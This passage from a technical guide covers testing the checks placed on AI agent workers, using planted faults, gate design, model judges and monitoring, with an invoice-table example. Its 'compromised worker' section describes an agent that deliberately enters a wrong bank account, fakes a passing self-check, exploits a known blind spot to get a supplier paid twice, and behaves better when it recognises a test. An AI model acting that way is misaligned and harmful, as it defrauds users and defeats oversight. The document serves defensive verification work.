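| Each worker's error rate with misleading evidence | No checks | Check close votes | Check at random | Check where the expected gain is largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.57% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 11.75% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

If each worker has an 80% chance of being wrong when the evidence is misleading, a close vote is the best sign of a wrong answer. At 90%, checking close votes does worse than choosing at random, because the workers are often unanimous and wrong. Misleading evidence occurs in 10% of cases, and all nine workers are then wrong with probability 0.9⁹, or 39%, which amounts to about 3.9% of all cases. All nine are right in about 12.1% of all cases. About one unanimous answer in four is therefore wrong, so the coordinator should check unanimous answers first.

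The verifier must not rely on the same misleading evidence as the workers. If the verifier is always wrong in cases with such evidence, and the workers are wrong in 80% of them, checking every case gives an overall error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than checking none. In the invoice example, this problem would arise if nine workers and a verifier all read text from the same faulty file reader.

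These figures come from calculation, not from trials with agents. In the model, every check takes the same resources and every error does the same harm. A real coordinator won't know in advance how often its workers make the same mistake. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest estimating that rate from cases with known answers, including ones where the workers agreed.

A coordinator with 200 checks might therefore use 150 on the tables that could do the most harm and choose the other 50 at random from the rest. The random checks would show how often supposedly safe tables are wrong, and they might catch an attack the coordinator had not thought to look for. The coordinator should choose the random tables only after the workers have returned their results, so that no worker can tell which tables will go unchecked.

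## Testing the check with planted faults

The worked example with 1,000 handoffs used invented catch rates. Before relying on a check, a designer can measure real ones by planting faults in finished work that someone has confirmed to be right, then running the check. Software engineers have tested their tests this way since the 1970s and call it mutation testing. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) applied it to the checks in their own software for running agents and found dozens of defects in checks that had passed review.

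### Five faults in the invoice table

For the invoices, the test could go like this:

1. Someone other than the worker compares all 37 rows with the invoices and corrects the table until it is right.
2. A program copies the table and plants one fault in each copy.
3. The worker runs the full self-check on each copy, without knowing that it is a test.
4. The designer counts the copies that pass, which are the false accepts.
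5. The worker runs the same check on untouched tables, and the designer counts the refusals, which are the false rejects.

Here are five faults, with invented results for 20 copies of each:

| Planted fault | What should catch it | Copies that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The row for invoice-22 is missing | The comparison with the saved file list | 0 of 20 |
| One amount has a 1 in place of a 7 | The full comparison of ten random rows | 14 of 20 |
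| One row has another supplier's bank account | The comparison of every account with its invoice | 1 of 20 |
| Invoice-08, a damaged file, has an invented row | The same comparison, because the file does not open | 3 of 20 |
| Invoice-12 has two identical rows | Nothing, if the script only looks for files without a row | 20 of 20 |

The overall false accept rate is 38%, but this average depends on the mix of faults the designer chose. The results for each type of fault are more useful because they show what to repair. A script that counts the rows for each file would catch every duplicate, and a larger sample would catch more wrong amounts.

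The untouched tables should come from several folders, since 40 runs on one table show only how the check treats that table. If the check refuses three of 40 good tables, its false reject rate is 7.5%. It makes sense to run the untouched tables first, because a check that refuses everything will also catch every planted fault. For example, *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a study of checks on software written by agents, reports that its own test software silently failed every test of one common type, and that this was discovered only when the agent under test disputed the results.

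A fault planted in the saved file may be easier to find than a real misreading, because the right amount is still in the worker's context. Song's planted errors also came from outside the reviewer's conversation. For a more realistic test, the designer could make the file reader return the wrong digit the first time, so the worker makes the mistake itself.

### Harmless changes and unusual good work

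A planted change may not make the work wrong. In a test by Bhardwaj and colleagues, an AI agent changed an invoice quantity from 50 to 50.0 and labelled it a fault. The check correctly passed the change because the numbers are equal. If the researchers had trusted the label, they would have altered a check that already worked.

Abrich (2026) guarded against this in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* by inspecting the stored data separately after each planted change. The study tested the graders of AppWorld and of WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a browser. The graders rejected 252 of 261 runs meant to have missing or wrong work. The other nine runs were correct because the field the edit left out already held the required value by default.

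The graders did worse when a run did everything the task asked but also something extra. When Abrich repeated the last action of 48 correct AppWorld runs, 39 still passed. The repeat added no record in 33 of those, so it may have been harmless. The other six were false accepts, such as a second payment request to the same coworker. A rule that counted new records rejected all six and still passed the correct runs. On WorkArena, all 36 valid runs that filled in an extra field passed when the grader ran once after submission. A designer should therefore plant additions as well as omissions and wrong values.

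Tests for false rejects need variety too, because good work can take more than one form. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write checks for 222 agent tasks, then ran the checks on hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones. False accept rates ranged from 4% to 21% and false reject rates from 30% to 79%. In the records they analysed in detail, most false rejects came from checks that rejected every solution to their task.

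The models could test their checks before submitting them. In the cases Yin and colleagues examined, the models had either tried only solutions that shared the check's mistaken assumptions or never got a correct solution to pass. One check rejected all nine valid solutions to a banking task because its list of permitted tools omitted a harmless lookup. For the invoices, the designer could test the check with reordered rows or a supplier's name written with "Ltd" instead of "Limited", if the assignment allows both.

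Designers may also be less aware of false rejects than of false accepts. Before their planted-fault tests, Bhardwaj and colleagues found six defects by hand. The documentation had disclosed three of the four that caused false accepts and neither of the two that caused false rejects. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the pattern is plausible, because a designer who had thought of an unusual kind of good work would probably have made the check accept it.

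### A gate the worker cannot write to

In *Bounded Loops*, a worker is any procedure that takes a specification and a set of files, may change the files, and returns a transcript. A gate reads the files without changing them and returns a verdict. It does not read the transcript, so the worker's claim to have finished has no effect on the verdict. The gate's code and reference data must be in files that the worker cannot write to.

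A self-check that the worker carries out does not meet this definition, but a protected script within it can. Planted faults can test both, but the results apply only to the version tested. A worker that can edit the check can change it afterwards.

Bhardwaj and colleagues use "independent" to mean that the worker and gate are separate and that the worker can't write to the gate. They don't claim that the two make different mistakes. A script written by the same model as the worker may contain the worker's misreading of the assignment.

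Their gates can return three verdicts: pass, reject, or unable to judge. A gate may return "unable to judge" only if someone called it incorrectly or one of its own protected files is missing or unreadable. If the worker's file is empty or broken, the gate must reject it.

24 of the gates had returned an unable-to-judge result for such files. This removed 84 of 233 test cases from the count, and the false accept rate looked perfect partly because the difficult cases were missing. A designer should confirm that every planted fault produced a verdict and investigate any that did not.

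### A check that passes because something is missing

Bhardwaj and colleagues use the term vacuity for a check that can pass when the thing it is supposed to check is missing. One of their gates required that debits equal credits in a set of accounts and that every transaction have a category. An empty set of accounts passed, because both totals were zero and no transaction lacked a category. The worker's instructions prohibited deleting transactions, but the gate didn't enforce this.

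The rule that every invoice row must be complete has the same weakness, because a table with no rows satisfies it. The comparison with the file list catches the missing rows.

It can be harder to spot when a check skips an item. Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it only checked citations to the law reports on its reference list. It never examined an invented case in an unlisted report, so the document passed. Yin and colleagues found a similar fault in the benchmark Terminal-Bench and excluded 35 of 37 tasks because the grader counted skipped tests as passes.

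Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 gate defects in their catalogue of 69 tasks, all in code that they had already released. They describe every one as a gate that an absent artifact could satisfy, but their own breakdown doesn't support this:

- 20 gates accepted faulty work.
- 14 still accepted faulty work after a partial repair.
- 11 reported that they were unable to judge when they should have rejected the work.
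- 2 rejected good work.

So at most 34 of the 47 are false accepts, and some of those had other causes. For example, one gate accepted a software version number that nobody had released.

### A check that relies on the worker's own answer

In the second defect, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call self-attestation, the item is present and the rule may be strict, but the check relies on a value supplied by whoever it is supposed to judge. Their software required every passing verdict to include a reason, but checked this by calling a function that belonged to the verdict itself. A gate could therefore return a verdict with a blank reason and a function that reported the reason as filled in.

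That comparison could have this defect too, because the worker is the one who saves the list. If the worker leaves the three damaged files off, the script passes the table. Requiring the list to exist doesn't help, because an incomplete list still meets that requirement. The coordinator should make the list, or have a program make it before the worker starts.

Checks that can pass wrong output may be common. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that work across several desktop programs, found that 76 of 135 final checks referred only to values computed during the run. A run could pass those checks with output that was consistent but wrong, so the study tied the checks to known correct results before using them.

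Bhardwaj and colleagues found three cases of self-attestation when they had two AI coding agents audit their code. Their planted faults could not have revealed these defects, because the faults changed only the worker's files and the defects were in the software around the gates. A designer should therefore also ask who supplied each value that a check uses, and whether the coordinator could get it elsewhere.

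### No false accepts, then 23.3%

After repairing their gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues found no false accepts among 209 planted faults. A simple program made 171 of the faults, and five AI agents wrote the other 38. Neither the program nor the agents had access to the gates, though the agents saw each task's purpose. This matters because a designer learns little by planting only the faults the check was written to catch.

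Finding no false accepts doesn't prove that the rate is zero. With no failures in *n* tests, the upper end of the 95% interval they used is:

3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

This gives 1.8% for 209 faults and 16% for the 20 tables with a missing row, though even 16% may be too optimistic. A script usually treats every copy of the same fault alike, so 20 copies may provide little more evidence than one. In 107 of the 109 groups in Abrich's study, all variants of the same task and edit received the same verdict.

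The 1.8% bound also applies only to faults like the ones Bhardwaj and colleagues planted. The program created each of its 171 faults by emptying a file, filling it with blank space or replacing its contents with filler text. The researchers had already used the same set of faults to find and repair defects in the gates. Their later measurement of zero missed faults showed that this set revealed no more defects, but not that the gates would catch other faults.

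To test this, they left the gates unchanged and planted a new family of faults that removed a file's content but kept its structure. Documents kept their headings but lost the text under them, and data files kept their required fields but lost the values. The gates accepted 14 of the 60 planted faults (23.3%, 95% interval 14.4% to 35.4%).

The first count of false accepts was 21 of 67, but seven of the changes turned out not to be faults. For instance, one task required tests without fixed pauses, and emptying the tests met that requirement by removing the pauses. Three of the 14 real false accepts came from gates much like one that the researchers had already repaired. One of these gates passed a data processing agreement that had all its clause headings but no clauses.

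The 23.3% doesn't estimate how often wrong work passes in ordinary use either, because nobody knows how often workers produce such hollow documents. But it shows how much a perfect score can depend on the choice of faults. If the designer repairs the invoice check until it catches all five faults, the next test should use different ones, such as a column of bank accounts shifted down by one row. The designer should record the result before repairing anything.

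Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their own gates on tasks they had chosen, mostly with faults from a program they had written. If none of them thought of a kind of fault, probably neither the gates nor the tests covered it. They did not test anyone else's software for running agents, so their rates are weak evidence about other checks. Abrich tested graders that other people had written, but chose the edits after reading the graders' code. This is a good way to find weaknesses but, as Abrich notes, it can't show how common they are.

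### How retries weaken a check

A worker that gets several attempts has several chances to get wrong work past the check. If the false accept rate is *f* and the worker makes *m* independent attempts that are all wrong, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*

The self-check for the invoices allows two rounds of repair, so the worker gets three attempts. With a false accept rate of 5%, the chance that the check accepts at least one of three faulty attempts is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With ten attempts, the chance is 40%.

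The danger is greatest when the worker can't do the task, for example because it must return 40 rows and three files won't open. Any result that passes the check is then a false accept. If instead each attempt is correct 80% of the time and the check never rejects correct work, the chance of accepting a wrong table within three attempts is only about 1.2%, because most workers succeed on the first try.

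The attempts may not be independent. A script returns the same result for an unchanged table, so resubmitting that table gains nothing. But if the worker learns from each rejection what the check tests, its later attempts may be more likely to pass without being correct. Bhardwaj and colleagues raise this possibility but have not measured it.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checking the same table again from checking a new attempt. If a model judge accepted a wrong table 5% of the time, independently on each reading, a majority of three readings would accept it only 0.7% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because a model is likely to repeat its mistake on the same table.

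### Requiring both a fixed check and a model judge

Some criteria are hard to check with a script, so a designer may want to add a model as a judge. If a table must pass both the script and the judge, the judge can't raise the false accept rate, because the script alone would also have accepted any wrong table that passes both. This is true however bad the judge is, even if a planted instruction makes it accept everything.

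Requiring a table to pass both checks can't lower the false reject rate, because the judge can refuse good tables that the script accepts. If passing either check were enough, the false accept rate couldn't fall, because the judge could let through wrong tables that the script had refused. The software by Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore always requires both.

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) shows how large the cost can be. The study planted faults in mathematical models for planning problems. A fixed set of tests missed 52.3% of the faults and refused no good model, while a Qwen judge missed 12.9% and refused 53.3% of the good models. Requiring both would therefore miss at most 12.9% of the faults but refuse more than half of the good work. A better judge, which took five votes from DeepSeek-V4-flash, missed 6.8% and refused 11.7%. (The fixed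 tests had no false rejects partly because the good models in the comparison had already passed them.)

The rule applies to one verdict on one table, and it can fail when the worker retries. Suppose the judge rejects a correct table, and the worker introduces an error in a bank account entry while trying to satisfy the judge. The new table might pass both checks, although the script alone would have accepted the correct one. A judge that often rejects correct tables can therefore increase the number of wrong tables the coordinator accepts.

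### When the worker is compromised

In the test with five faults, an honest worker looked for an error that someone else had planted. It caught a swapped bank account in 19 of 20 copies, but the test doesn't show what a worker would do if it had swapped the account on purpose. That worker could skip the comparison and report a match every time.

The results for a script that the worker cannot alter still hold, but a malicious worker can choose which fault to introduce. If it knows or guesses that duplicate rows always pass, it can use them to have a supplier paid twice. The designer should therefore judge the check by its worst result in the table rather than by the average of 38%.

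To test whether a planted instruction would steer a worker, the designer has to put one in an invoice and let the worker do the whole job. This can show whether the worker enters the wrong account and whether its report mentions the instruction. But a worker that resists one instruction may follow another, and a model may behave better if it recognises a test. If the bad behaviour comes from training, the designer may not know what would trigger it.

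### What to record in use

A check's error rates can change after the test. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that a check with outdated reference data rejects good work, and somebody complains. The check may also stop examining the right part of the work when the format changes, in which case it passes more wrong work and nobody may notice. The researchers propose rerunning the same planted faults as the project changes, but have not yet tried this over time.

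For each handoff, the coordinator should record:

- the versions of the worker's model, the check and its reference data
- the verdict on every attempt, including "unable to judge"
- the result of each step of the check
- any error that someone finds later, and how they found it.

A person or a reliable independent verifier should also examine a random sample of both passed and refused tables. Suppose 900 of 1,000 tables pass. If two of 90 sampled passed tables are wrong, about 20 of the 900 probably are. If 40 of 50 sampled refused tables are wrong, about 80 of the 100 probably are. That makes about 100 wrong tables, of which 20 passed, so the estimated false accept rate is 20%. Of the roughly 900 correct tables, 20 were refused, so the estimated false reject rate is about 2%. The false accept rate is very uncertain because it depends on only two errors found in the sampled passes.

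The coordinator should also re-estimate how reliable a pass is when the worker changes. Here about 2% of the passed tables are wrong. If a new worker gets only half of its tables right, about one passed table in six will be wrong, even if the check's two error rates stay the same.

This assumes that the check catches the new worker's mistakes as often as the old one's. A new model may make different mistakes, so the designer should repeat the planted-fault test after any change of model and add copies of the real errors found in the samples.
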